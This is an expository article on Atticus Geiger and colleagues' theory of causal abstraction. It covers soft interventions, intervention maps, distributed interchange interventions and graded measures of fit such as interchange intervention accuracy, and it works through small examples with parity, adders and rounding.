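# Soft interventions and approximate fit in Atticus Geiger's theory of causal abstraction

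## Causal models and exact abstraction

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. Researchers have applied it to weather patterns, brains and batteries, which have so many interacting parts that a complete description would explain little. In artificial intelligence, the detailed model is usually a neural network, and the simple one is an algorithm that the network may be carrying out. Inspecting every weight in the network doesn't tell a person why it answers as it does. An algorithm would explain this if it matched the network's inner workings and not only its answers. Causal abstraction provides a test for this match, so it matters to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer neural networks.

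To run the test, a researcher changes something inside the detailed model, makes the corresponding change in the simple model, and checks whether the two still match. In the standard form of the theory, every such intervention fixed a variable to a constant value, and the answer was yes or no. Atticus Geiger, then at Stanford University, and several co-authors extended the theory in two ways. They widened the interventions to include replacing or editing the rule by which a variable gets its value, and they introduced a measured degree of fit in place of the yes-or-no answer. These extensions are separate, so two models can agree exactly under the wider interventions, and a researcher can measure partial agreement using only the old ones. Researchers call some of the wider interventions "soft", but the term has nothing to do with approximation here.

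Both extensions met a practical need. The older theory could not express an increase in a network's weights, because this changes how the network's internal values are computed without holding any of them constant. Under a yes-or-no test, an algorithm that correctly describes nearly everything a network does fails just as a worthless one does. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern had already proposed an approximate version of the theory in 2019; Geiger's version lets the user choose more of how fit is measured.

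The first paper was *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022), by Riccardo Massidda of the University of Pisa, the first author, with Geiger, Thomas Icard and Davide Bacciu. It appeared as a preprint in November 2022 and at the Conference on Causal Learning and Reasoning in 2023. Massidda and colleagues deliberately leave approximation aside. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents the general theory, including both the most general class of interventions and the graded measure. Geiger, the first author, and ten others first posted it in January 2023 and published it in volume 26 of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in May 2025. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025), whose first author is Theodora-Mara Pîslar of the University of Amsterdam, appeared in March 2025 and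 covers algorithms that fit a network only in part. Geiger is the only author common to all three papers.

### Causal models and hard interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from the values of other variables. The model also takes values from outside, through variables called exogenous. For an algorithm or a network, these variables are the input. If no variable depends on itself through a loop, the model acts as a function from inputs to states, where a state gives a value to every variable inside the model.

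A hard intervention fixes one or more variables to constant values. It replaces the mechanisms of those variables with constants and leaves every other mechanism unchanged, so the change affects only the fixed variables and those that depend on them. The notation X ← 4 means that X has the value 4 whatever the input.

Massidda and colleagues illustrate abstraction with an arithmetic example. The low-level model L takes two integers as input, copies them into the variables X1 and X2, and computes X3 = X1 · X2. The high-level model H takes two truth values, copies them into Y1 and Y2, and sets Y3 to True if at least one of Y1 and Y2 is True. If True stands for "even", H models parity, because a product is even exactly when at least one of its factors is.

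Two maps connect the models. The state map τ translates a state of L into a state of H, here by replacing each integer with True if it is even and False if it is odd. The intervention map ω assigns to an intervention on L the corresponding intervention on H, so that X2 ← 4 becomes Y2 ← True. H is an exact abstraction of L if, for every permitted intervention i on L and every input e,

τ(L_i(e)) = H_ω(i)(τ(e)).

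On the left, L runs on input e under intervention i, and τ translates the resulting state. On the right, τ translates the input first, and H then runs on it under the corresponding intervention ω(i). Intervening and then translating must always give the same result as translating and then intervening. (Strictly, inputs and internal states need separate translation maps. In this example both take parities, and one letter can serve for the two.)

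The input (3, 5) gives a quick check. Both numbers are odd, so the input to H is (False, False).

| Intervention on L | State of L | Its translation | Intervention on H | State of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (3, 5, 15) | (False, False, False) | none | (False, False, False) |
| X2 ← 4 | (3, 4, 12) | (False, True, True) | Y2 ← True | (False, True, True) |
| X3 ← 8 | (3, 5, 8) | (False, False, True) | Y3 ← True | (False, False, True) |

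The third and fifth columns agree in every row. They would agree for any other input and any other hard intervention, because the parity of a product depends only on the parities of its factors, which τ preserves.

A slight change to H shows why the test needs interventions. If Y3 reads the two inputs directly instead of reading Y1 and Y2, the altered model still gives the same states as H on every input when nobody intervenes, so passive observation cannot tell the two apart. Applying X2 ← 4 to L on input (3, 5) makes the product even. In the altered model, Y2 becomes True, but Y3 still depends on the two odd inputs and stays False, which shows that the model's causal structure is wrong.

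### Deriving the intervention map from the state map

The choice of ω looks obvious in the parity example, but the first general definition let the modeller choose any ω that met three conditions. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gave this definition for exact transformations between causal models whose inputs follow a probability distribution. First, when L is run under an intervention and τ translates the resulting states, their distribution must equal the one H produces under the corresponding intervention. Second, ω must reach every permitted intervention on H. Third, ω must preserve order, which means that if one intervention on L fixes everything that another fixes, to the same values, and possibly more, the same must hold of their counterparts on H.

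Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, objected that this allows pairs of models that nobody would regard as descriptions of the same thing. Some of their counterexamples rely on the probability distributions. For example, two unrelated models may allow only the empty intervention, which changes nothing, and each may have a distribution that puts all its weight on a single input. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, using a τ that maps every state of one model to the only state the other produces.

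Another counterexample relies on the freedom to choose ω. Two models each have variables X1 and X2 with values 0 and 1. In model A, X2 copies X1. In model B, each variable copies its own input, with no causal link between them. Suppose the only permitted interventions on A set X1, and those on B set both variables to the same value. Setting X1 to 1 in A gives the state (1, 1), and so does setting both variables to 1 in B. If τ is the identity and ω pairs these interventions, each model again counts as a transformation of the other, although X1 causes X2 only in A.

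Beckers and Halpern closed this gap by computing ω from τ. They use the restriction set of an intervention, which is the set of all states in which the fixed variables have their assigned values, whether or not the mechanisms could produce those states. For X2 ← 4 in the parity example, the restriction set contains every triple of integers with 4 in the middle, including (1, 4, 9), which L would never produce under that intervention. Applying τ to every state in this set gives the set of all triples of truth values with True in the middle, which is the restriction set of Y2 ← True. So ω(X2 ← 4) must be Y2 ← True, and by the same calculation so must ω(X2 ← 6). No two hard interventions on H share a restriction set, so ω has at most one possible value for each intervention on L.

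ω is undefined for some interventions. Another of their examples has 99 voters in three groups of 33, with a high-level model that records only each group's total and the winner. Fixing all the votes in a group corresponds to fixing that group's total. Fixing one voter's choice to "yes" corresponds to no high-level intervention, because the translated set contains every state in which the group's total lies between 1 and 33. The total is therefore not fixed, but it is not free either, since it cannot be 0.

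The derivation rules out the trick with models A and B. If τ is the identity, ω must be the identity as well, and setting X1 alone is not a permitted intervention on B. Beckers and Halpern added two further requirements. First, the condition must hold for every distribution over inputs, which amounts to checking it for each input, as in the equation above. Second, τ must be surjective, meaning that every state of H must be the translation of at least one state of the detailed model L. Zennaro (2022) describes surjectivity as a staple of abstraction in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, a review of the competing definitions. Massidda and colleagues based their own definition on the tightened one.

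Even with ω derived in this way, whether a high-level model is an exact abstraction depends on which interventions the researcher permits. Beckers and Halpern give the example of an object near the ground. The low-level model has its velocity, height and mass, and the high-level model has only its kinetic and potential energy. If an intervention sets only the mass, any pair of energies is still possible for some velocity and height, so the translated restriction set contains every high-level state and ω gives the empty intervention. But doubling the mass from 1 to 2 kilograms at a velocity of 1 metre per second doubles the kinetic energy from 0.5 to 1 joule, while the high-level model stays at 0.5, so the condition fails. If the researcher permits only interventions that set velocity, height and mass together, the condition holds and the energy model is an exact abstraction.

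### Alignments and interchange interventions

So far, τ may mix all the low-level variables together, so a high-level variable need not have a location in the detailed model. Interpretability researchers usually want to know where in a network a quantity is located, and for that they use an alignment (unrelated to aligning AI with human values). In the definition by Geiger and colleagues, an alignment divides the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a group of leftovers that the high-level model leaves out. Each group except the leftovers has a rule that maps its values to a value of the corresponding high-level variable. Together, these rules determine τ and also ω, which is defined on interventions that fix whole groups. In the parity example, each group contains one variable, and the rule is to take its parity.

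The worked example for neural networks is a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, where each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The correct output is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise. An obvious algorithm uses two intermediate variables, Y1 for whether the first pair matches and Y2 for whether the second does, and outputs True when they are equal. The network has eight input neurons, two for each shape. The alignment assigns the first four neurons of the first hidden layer to Y1, the other four to Y2, and the two output neurons to the algorithm's output. It leaves the remaining neurons unassigned.

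To test whether those four neurons play the causal role of Y1, a researcher has to set them to specific values, but most combinations of four real numbers don't correspond to anything about shapes. An interchange intervention therefore takes the values from another run. The model processes one input, the base, while chosen internal variables are set to the values they take on a different input, the source. This is a hard intervention because those values are constants once the source is chosen.

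Suppose the base is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square). The first pair matches and the second does not, so Y1 is True, Y2 is False and the algorithm outputs False. Suppose the source is (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle). Then Y1 is False, Y2 is True and the output is again False. If the algorithm runs on the base with Y1 taken from the source, both intermediate variables are False, so they are equal and the output is True. If the alignment is correct, copying the activations of the first four hidden neurons from the source run into the base run must also change the network's output to True. Neither input produces that output without the intervention, so a network would fail this test if it simply gave the source's output or if the swap had no effect on it.

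Interchange interventions also determine what the hidden activations mean. Geiger and colleagues set the rules for the input and output neurons by hand and obtain the others by running both models on every input. They assign the first group's activations on each input the value that Y1 has on that input. Activations that no input produces receive no value, and ω is undefined for them. The procedure fails if two inputs lead to the same activations in the first group but to different values of Y1. In that case no consistent rule exists, and the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network under that alignment.

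With three shapes in four positions, there are 81 possible inputs. These give 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources, one for Y1 and one for Y2. Geiger and colleagues designed the network's weights by hand so that the two models would agree in every case, and they supply code to check this. A trained network's weights are not designed this way, and a single disagreement among the more than half a million cases makes exact abstraction fail.

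## Soft interventions and edited mechanisms

A soft intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with another function, which may still depend on other variables. Massidda and colleagues place two constraints on the new function. It must have the same domain and codomain as the old one, so an integer variable stays an integer variable. It may also depend only on variables that the old mechanism depended on, so an intervention can remove causal links but never add them. A constant function meets both constraints, so hard interventions are a special case of soft ones. The 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues drops the second constraint, so the new function can depend on any variable in the model.

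In the parity model, let E1 and E2 be the two integer inputs of L, and U1 and U2 the matching truth values in H. The intervention X2 ← 2·E2 doubles the second integer instead of copying it. This intervention is soft because X2 still varies with the input. Its counterpart on H is the hard intervention Y2 ← True, because a doubled integer is always even. On input (3, 5), L now gives (3, 10, 30), which translates to (False, True, True), and H reaches the same state when Y2 is held at True. Other soft interventions on X2 have different counterparts.

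| Change to L | Effect on the parity of X2 | Counterpart on H |
|---|---|---|
| X2 ← 2·E2 | always even | Y2 ← True (hard) |
| X2 ← E2 + 1 | flips | Y2 ← not U2 (soft) |
| X2 ← E2 + 2 | stays the same | no intervention |

To find counterparts in general, Massidda and colleagues extend the restriction set to soft interventions. The set contains every state in which the changed variables have values that the new function can produce. For X2 ← 2·E2, these states are the triples whose middle number is even, and τ maps this set to the restriction set of Y2 ← True.

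If H permits only hard interventions, this still determines ω. But different soft interventions, unlike hard ones, often share a restriction set. The function E2 + 1 can produce any integer, so X2 ← E2 + 1 has the same restriction set as the empty intervention, even though it flips every parity. One soft intervention precedes another if its restriction set contains the other's. Massidda and colleagues call this relation a partial ordering, but it is only a preorder, because X2 ← E2 + 1 and the empty intervention each precede the other, which two different items in a partial order cannot do.

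### Why the old test leaves two answers

A second version of the parity model shows the problems that shared restriction sets can cause. X1 copies E1 as before, but X2 is now E2·(X1 + 1), and X3 is still X1·X2. If X1 is odd, X1 + 1 is even and so is X2, so X1 and X2 are never both odd. In H, Y2 is therefore True if U2 is True or Y1 is False, so Y1 and Y2 are never both False.

If we replace the product with a sum, X3 ← X1 + X2, the natural counterpart is to make Y3 True when Y1 equals Y2, because a sum is even exactly when both numbers have the same parity. But making Y3 True when Y1 and Y2 are both True also passes the test.

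| Y1 | Y2 | "Y1 equals Y2" | "Y1 and Y2" | Does any input lead here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True | yes |
| True | False | False | False | yes |
| False | True | False | False | yes |
| False | False | True | False | no |

The two functions differ only in the last row, which never occurs. Both can produce True and False, so they also have the same restriction sets.

Massidda and colleagues prove more generally that ω is not unique, whatever the low-level model, if H permits two different interventions on one variable that give it the same value on every input and whose functions have the same set of possible outputs. Since ω must reach every permitted intervention on H, each of the two has a counterpart in L, and swapping these counterparts violates none of the conditions. The paper's example gives only one low-level intervention, but setting X3 to X1·X2 + X1 + X2 provides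 a second. This expression is even only when both numbers are even, so the intervention matches "Y1 and Y2". The old test allows ω to swap this intervention with the one that uses the sum.

### Checking states that never occur

The repair is to compare the mechanisms themselves in every state, reachable or not. H is a soft abstraction of L if the restriction sets match as before and, for every permitted intervention i, every state x and every input e,

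τ(F^i(x, e)) = G^ω(i)(τ(x), τ(e)).

Here F^i(x, e) is the result of applying each of L's mechanisms once, with i in place, to the values in x and e. G^ω(i) does the same for H. This equation compares a single step of the two models from an arbitrary starting point, whereas the older one compared the states they end up in.

In the example, no input leads to the state (1, 1, 1), because X1 and X2 are both odd, but the equation still applies to it. From this state, with the input (1, 1) and the sum in place, one step of L gives X1 = 1, X2 = 1·(1 + 1) = 2 and X3 = 1 + 1 = 2, which translates to (False, True, True). In H, "Y1 equals Y2" gives the same result, but "Y1 and Y2" gives False for Y3, so it is ruled out.

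The same reasoning makes ω unique in every case. Because τ is surjective, every combination of a state and an input of H is the translation of some combination in L. The equation therefore determines the output of H's altered mechanisms for every possible argument, so any two candidates for ω(i) that satisfy it have identical mechanisms. The new condition also implies the old one. If L comes to rest in a state under i, then F^i leaves that state unchanged, so H's altered mechanisms leave its translation unchanged too.

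Some good descriptions now fail. In L, let X1 copy the input, X2 copy X1, and X3 copy X2, with every variable either 0 or 1. Let H have only Y1, which copies the input, and Y3, which copies Y1, and let τ keep X1 and X3 and drop X2. If the permitted interventions are the hard ones on X1 and X3, H is an exact abstraction of L. But from the state (0, 1, 0) with input 0, one step of L gives (0, 0, 1), which translates to (0, 1), while one step of H from the translated starting state (0, 0) gives (0, 0). The results differ because the next value of X3 depends on X2, which τ drops.

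Massidda and colleagues write in the published paper that soft abstraction and the older definition are equivalent when all permitted interventions are hard. Their appendix proves that soft abstraction implies the older kind but does not prove the converse, and this chain shows that the converse is false. The difference matters for neural networks because an alignment that skips a hidden layer can fail in the same way.

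### Calculating the high-level intervention

With an alignment in place, uniqueness leads to an explicit formula for ω. If i changes some of the low-level variables in the group for Y, then the new mechanism for Y is

g(y, u) = τ_Y(F^i(τ⁻¹(y), τ⁻¹(u))),

where F^i is restricted to Y's group. In words, translate the high-level values down to L, run the changed mechanisms once, and translate the result back up. Usually many low-level values translate to the same high-level value, but if H is a soft abstraction of L, any choice among them gives the same answer.

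Massidda and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit that adds two bits. X1 and X2 copy the inputs. X3 is the carry, which is 1 only if both bits are 1, and X4 is the low bit of the sum, which is 1 if exactly one of them is. In H, Y1 and Y2 are the same two input bits, and Y3 is a single number, Y1 + Y2. The group for Y3 contains X3 and X4, and the rule 2·X3 + X4 gives its value.

Suppose the low bit is stuck at 1, so the intervention is X4 ← 1. For Y1 = Y2 = 1, translating down gives X1 = X2 = 1. The carry is then 1, the intervention sets the low bit to 1, and translating up gives 3. The other rows work the same way.

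| Y1 | Y2 | Carry X3 | Y3 normally | Y3 after X4 ← 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The last column is 2·Y1·Y2 + 1. A hard intervention on L has become a soft intervention on H, the reverse of what happened when doubling fixed a parity. The older theory had no counterpart for X4 ← 1, because the intervention's translated restriction set contains the states in which Y3 is 1 or 3, and no hard intervention has that set. The example also requires that Y3 be allowed to take the value 3, even though two bits never add up to 3.

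The formula removes the search for ω, and Massidda and colleagues suggest that researchers can therefore use it to test for abstraction. But the theorem assumes that H is already a soft abstraction of L. If that is in doubt, the formula gives at most one candidate, and the researcher still has to check the equation in every state. In the chain with the missing X2, the formula gives no definite candidate, because the answer depends on which value one picks for X2.

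The paper claims that ω always maps the empty intervention to the empty intervention, but its proof has a gap. The appendix reuses the proof from the hard case, which relies on the empty intervention being the only one whose restriction set contains every state. The claim fails in a case the paper does not consider, where each model has one bit. L copies its input, X = E, H negates its input, Y = not U, and τ leaves every value unchanged. The only other permitted interventions are X ← not E on L and Y ← U on H. ω maps the empty intervention on L to Y ← U, and X ← not E to the empty intervention on H. All four restriction sets contain both states, ω reaches every permitted intervention on H, and the equation holds throughout. So H counts as a soft abstraction of L, although the two models produce opposite outputs from the same input when there is no intervention.

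Requiring ω to map the empty intervention to itself closes the gap. The explicit formula needs this requirement too. Under the theorem behind it, an intervention on L can change only the high-level variables whose groups it touches, but in the one-bit case the empty intervention changes Y without touching any group.

### Predicting the effects of actions

Soft abstraction relates two models, but people also use causal models to predict the effects of their actions. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, call a model interventionally valid if it predicts the right distribution for every action that counts as one of its interventions. Validity therefore depends on the rule for which actions count. If an action counts as an intervention whenever its results match the model's prediction for that intervention, no experiment can refute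 a model that fits the observational data. One of their rules avoids this circularity by recognising only perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from its causes. Under this rule, an action counts as setting Y to 0 if Y is always 0 afterwards, no new dependencies appear, and every other variable still depends on its causes, or keeps its old distribution if it has none.

Their counterexample adds one bit to the adder. X0 copies an input of its own, affects nothing else, and corresponds to Y0 in H. All three inputs are fair coin flips, and the only available action sets X0 to 0 and X4 to 1. This is a perfect intervention on L, and L predicts its effects correctly. In H, the action makes Y0 always 0, while Y3 becomes 2·Y1·Y2 + 1, which still depends on Y1 and Y2. The rule therefore counts the action only as Y0 ← 0. H predicts that Y3 will average 1 under that intervention, but the true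 average is 1.5. H is therefore not valid, even though L is valid and H is a soft abstraction of L with an alignment.

The prediction is wrong because the rule leaves out a soft change to Y3. The intervention map ω translates the same action into Y0 ← 0 together with Y3 ← 2·Y1·Y2 + 1, and with both changes H predicts 1.5. But using ω requires knowing which low-level intervention took place. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that finding this out would presumably take a model at a still lower level, and so on without end. They make an exception for neural networks, where the network itself is a causal model and nobody disputes what it means to set a neuron's activation. Their objection is stronger for weather or brains.

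### Supplying the intervention map by hand

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, restate the theory using category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine. Their interventions may give a variable new causes as long as this creates no loops. Beckers and Halpern, and later Massidda and colleagues, derived ω from τ. Lorenz and Tull instead have the modeller supply ω, so τ is no longer guaranteed to determine it.

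In its place, their definition of strong causal abstraction requires H to permit every hard intervention, because the combined effects of these interventions are enough to identify a causal model. It also requires making no intervention on one model to correspond to making none on the other, which excludes the one-bit case. Lorenz and Tull compare the states that the two models reach from each input, not single steps from arbitrary states, so the chain with the missing X2 passes.

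They also suggest that ω should respect succession, meaning that translating the combined effect of two successive interventions should give the same result as translating each one and then combining the translations. Geiger and colleagues also study how interventions combine in an even wider class.

### Editing a mechanism instead of replacing it

Hard and soft interventions both discard a variable's old mechanism. This is a problem when one quantity is spread over several neurons that also carry other quantities, because replacing a neuron's mechanism changes everything the neuron carries. Geiger and colleagues therefore introduce the interventional, an operation that takes the old mechanisms and returns new ones that can depend on them.

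Suppose X copies an input between 0 and 99, and the input is 52. An interventional that sets the tens digit to 7 keeps the units digit and gives 72. A second one that sets the units digit to 3 then gives 73. Soft interventions do not build on each other like this, because each one replaces the whole mechanism. The units edit would be the mechanism "copy the input, but with 3 as its units digit". Applied after the tens edit, it would erase that edit and give 53.

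For some edits, the order matters. Doubling 20 and then adding 1 gives 41, but adding 1 first gives 42. Geiger and colleagues use the term "intervention algebras" for classes of interventionals that share two properties with hard interventions. Edits to different variables give the same result in either order, and when two edits target the same variable, the later one overrides the earlier one. Digit edits have both properties if each digit counts as a variable. The tens and units digits can be set in either order, and setting the tens digit to 7 and then to 4 is the same as setting it to 4. A class with these properties can be treated as a set of hard interventions on new variables, in this case the two digits.

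For neural networks, the new variables are usually combinations of neurons. Suppose two neurons N1 and N2 together encode two features, A = N1 + N2 and B = N1 − N2. The neurons have the values 3 and 1 on the base input, and 6 and 2 on the source input. A researcher wants to set A to its value on the source input without changing B.

| Operation on the base run | N1 | N2 | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
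| none | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| copy N1 from the source | 6 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| copy N2 from the source | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| copy both neurons | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| copy only A | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |

Copying whole neurons cannot give A = 8 and B = 2. The last row is a distributed interchange intervention, which translates the neurons' values into A and B, replaces A with its value from the source run, and translates back. The translation must be one-to-one so that no information is lost. Holding the neurons at 5 and 3 would produce the same numbers for this base input, but would also fix B at 2 for every other input. The interventional sets A to 8 and keeps whatever value of B the network computes.

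Lorenz and Tull note that earlier work used such interventions without deriving their form or defining the kind of abstraction they test. They supply both by first using a one-to-one map to turn the network into an equivalent model over the new variables, then relating that model to H through an ordinary alignment. They require the equivalent model to be free of loops, but the map can create them. For example, if X2 copies X1 and the new variables are their sum and difference, the sum depends on its own value. Mixing neurons within one layer of a feed-forward network avoids this, because those neurons do not depend on one another.

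## Measuring how closely two models agree

The graded notion of abstraction comes from the general theory paper by Geiger and colleagues and from earlier work by others. Massidda and colleagues do not cover approximation. Exact abstraction requires the state of the low-level model L, translated by τ, to equal the state of the high-level model H. All the proposals measure how far apart these two states are and combine the results from many interventions into one number.

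### The largest disagreement

In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) use the largest distance. H is an approximate abstraction of L with error α if the two states are at most α apart for every input and permitted intervention. An error of 0 is equivalent to exact abstraction. Their running example is a model that other researchers had learned from maps of wind and sea surface temperature over the equatorial Pacific. The model reduces each map to one variable, and one value of the temperature variable matches the climate pattern El Niño. Its predictions were useful but not perfect, so it did not count as an abstraction under the exact theory.

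The user chooses how to measure the distance between states, because people care about different variables. If a model predicts both height and gender, a researcher interested only in height can give gender a weight of zero. H could then have an error of 0 and still be wrong about gender every time. A zero weight also breaks Beckers and colleagues' requirement that only identical states have distance 0.

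If the inputs follow a probability distribution, the definition averages the distance over inputs but still takes the largest average over interventions. Another version uses the probability that the distance reaches some threshold, for users who worry only about serious errors.

Another version covers high-level interventions that people can carry out in many ways. Superheating one corner of a room and freezing the rest could bring the average to 70°F, but people don't heat rooms that way. This version therefore averages over the low-level ways of carrying out each high-level intervention, weighted by how likely they are, and then takes the largest average. Geiger and colleagues say that this work, unlike their own measure, takes a maximum instead of using a probability distribution over interventions, but that description leaves out this version.

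### Errors along a chain

Modellers often simplify in steps, so they need to know how errors accumulate. If H is an exact abstraction of L, and a third model stays within α of H, then the third model describes L with an error of at most α. The error can be larger when the approximation comes first. Beckers and colleagues show that if L is only within α of a more accurate detailed model, then H describes that model with an error of up to kα, where k is the largest factor by which τ stretches a distance. This factor can be large. For example, if τ rounds numbers down to the nearest hundred, 99 and 100 become 0 and 100, so a distance of 1 becomes a distance of 100.

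In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) designed a measure for which the total error of successive simplifications is at most the sum of their separate errors. They motivate it with a model of two air conditioners that affect the temperature of a room. The first simplification removes the influence of the second unit, and the next removes the influence of the first unit. The table compares the predicted temperatures when both units are at setting 100. It uses Rischel and Weichwald's measure and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

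| Simplification | KL divergence | Their measure |
|---|---|---|
| remove the second unit's influence | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| then remove the first unit's influence | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| both steps together | 1.52 | 0.37 |

Measured by KL divergence, the two small errors add up to 0.61, but the combined error is more than twice that. The original model predicts a temperature above 1 in 39% of cases, and the final one in about 1% (the paper prints 0.01%, which doesn't match its formulas). Rischel and Weichwald also prove that two steps with arbitrarily small KL divergences can produce an arbitrarily large combined divergence.

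Their own measure is the Jensen-Shannon distance. If a fair coin decides which of two models produces an outcome, the distance is the square root of the information the outcome gives about the coin flip. The error of an abstraction is the largest distance over all high-level interventions. The error of two successive abstractions is at most the sum of their separate errors.

Rischel and Weichwald also object to letting the user choose a distance between states. To choose one, the user has to decide how much each high-level variable matters before knowing whether the high-level model H is any good. And a user who knows exactly what task H is for can test it directly on that task, without comparing it with L.

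### The approximate transformation

Geiger and colleagues take the opposite view and leave even more to the user. Their approximate transformation is the number

S_{i∼P} [ Sim( τ(L_i), H_ω(i) ) ].

Here the intervention i also sets the input. The interventions may be hard or soft, or they may edit mechanisms, as long as they form an intervention algebra. The user supplies Sim, P and S.

Sim is a similarity or distance between two states of H, and it determines which variables count and how serious each mismatch is. P is a probability distribution over interventions, and it determines how much each one counts. It covers only interventions for which ω is defined, so the score doesn't measure the effect of changes to L that have no counterpart in H. S is a summary statistic such as the mean, which can hide a rare large error among many good cases, or the maximum, which depends only on the worst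 case. If S is the maximum and P gives some weight to every permitted intervention, the score is the worst-case error of Beckers and colleagues for a fixed translation of inputs.

Geiger and colleagues leave these choices open because the right measure of faithfulness depends on the situation. Safety might require an explanation of an AI system to be perfectly faithful on some inputs, while errors on others matter less. They also want a common format for comparing interpretability methods, but two scores are comparable only if they use the same three choices. The definition also allows KL divergence as a measure, and the air conditioner example shows that errors measured this way may not add up along a chain.

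### Rounded addition

In the paper's worked example, L adds two whole numbers and H adds only multiples of ten. The state map τ rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 27 and 15, L gives 42, which τ rounds down to 40, while H adds 20 and 10 to get 30. The results differ because 7 + 5 produces a carry, and a carry always makes them differ by exactly 10. For 21 and 15 there is no carry, and both results are 30.

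Geiger and colleagues consider interventions that set both numbers, take the absolute difference between the two sums as the distance, and use the mean. They call the distribution uniform, although no uniform distribution over all whole numbers exists. Only the last digits matter, however, so it is enough that all 100 pairs of last digits are equally likely. A last digit of 0 never causes a carry, 1 does so only with 9, 2 with 8 or 9, and so on, which makes 0 + 1 + … + 9 = 45 pairs. The mean error is therefore 0.45 × 10 = 4.5. (The paper's formulas use the symbol for the remainder after division by 10 where they should round down, but the result is the same.)

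Other choices give very different scores for the same two models.

| Last digits | What Sim measures | Statistic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9, equally likely | size of the error | mean | 4.5 |
| 0 to 9, equally likely | size of the error | maximum | 10 |
| 0 to 9, equally likely | 1 if the sums agree, 0 if not | mean | 55% |
| 0 to 4 only | size of the error | mean | 0 |
| 5 to 9 only | size of the error | mean | 10 |

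The score in the fourth row is perfect because small digits never carry. A mean error of 0 guarantees agreement only on the interventions that P gives weight to.

The example also shows a slip in the definition. Geiger and colleagues call H an η-approximate abstraction if the score is above a cutoff η. This works for a similarity such as the 55%, but a higher distance means a worse fit, so a distance such as 4.5 has to be below the cutoff.

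Rischel and Weichwald's measure gives yet another answer. Setting H's two numbers to 20 and 10 stands for setting L's to any pair from 20–29 and 10–19. If all last digits are equally likely, L's sum rounds down to 30 in 55% of cases and to 40 in 45%, while H always gives 30. The distance between these two distributions is about 0.43, on the same scale as the air conditioner figures, which has a maximum of 0.83. The distance would be the same if missing a carry put H off by 1,000 instead of 10. Their measure doesn't require the user to choose a distance, but it cannot distinguish a small error from a huge one.

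### Interchange intervention accuracy

For neural networks, the usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. In the general formula, P is a distribution over interchange interventions, Sim is 1 if the translated outputs match and 0 otherwise, and S is the mean.

Because Sim compares only outputs, IIA can be 100% even when exact abstraction fails. Suppose an algorithm computes Y1, copies it into Y2, and outputs Y1, while in the network the neurons aligned with Y2 read the input directly instead of Y1. Changing Y1 then changes Y2 in the algorithm but not in the network. The outputs still agree after every intervention, so the mismatch in Y2 doesn't lower the score. IIA also scores an answer the same whether the network prefers it strongly or only narrowly. Measures based on the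 network's output probabilities would distinguish these cases, and the general formula allows such measures.

The score also depends on which pairs of inputs the researcher samples. Suppose a network perfectly solves the hierarchical equality task, which has two pairs of shapes in each input. Four of its neurons record whether the first pair matches, but no later neuron uses their values, so swapping them never changes the network's output. In the algorithm, swapping Y1 changes the output whenever the first pair matches in one input but not in the other. A random pair of shapes matches with probability 1/3, so the base and the source agree on whether the first pair matches with probability (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9.

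| Base and source inputs | IIA for the unused neurons |
|---|---|
| the same input twice | 100% |
| all 6,561 combinations, equally likely | 56% |
| only combinations that differ in Y1 | 0% |

The neurons play no causal role in any of these rows. Geiger and colleagues point out that when the base and the source are always the same input, IIA is the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

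### LIME as a special case

LIME, a popular method for explaining individual predictions, fits a simple model to a network's behaviour near one input. Its fidelity score is the average distance between the two models' outputs over a set of similar inputs, so a lower score means closer agreement. Geiger and colleagues show that this is also an approximate transformation. Choosing an input counts as an intervention, P gives equal weight to every input in the set, S is the mean, and τ and ω leave everything unchanged.

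LIME does not intervene inside either model, so it gives the same explanation for two networks that behave alike but work differently. Its supporters present this as an advantage because the method works with any kind of model, but it is a serious limitation for finding out how a network computes its answers. A lookup table listing the correct answer for all 81 inputs of the equality task would get a perfect score against the handmade network from the first section, even though the table has no variable for whether a pair matches.

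### States that look alike but act differently

In the rounding example, 20 and 29 have the same value in H but can lead to different sums. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, handle such cases by changing how they define H instead of recording an error. Exact abstraction relies on what they call the abstract invariance condition, under which two low-level values can share a high-level value only if they have the same downstream effects. Total cholesterol violates this condition because it adds together a type that raises the rate of heart disease and one that lowers it.

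Their main example has two insurance companies that offer three plans. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap, and plan 3 is expensive. Claims succeed with probability 0.9 under plans 1 and 3, but only 0.1 under plan 2. If H records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive, the probability of success under a cheap plan could be either 0.9 or 0.1, depending on which cheap plan was chosen.

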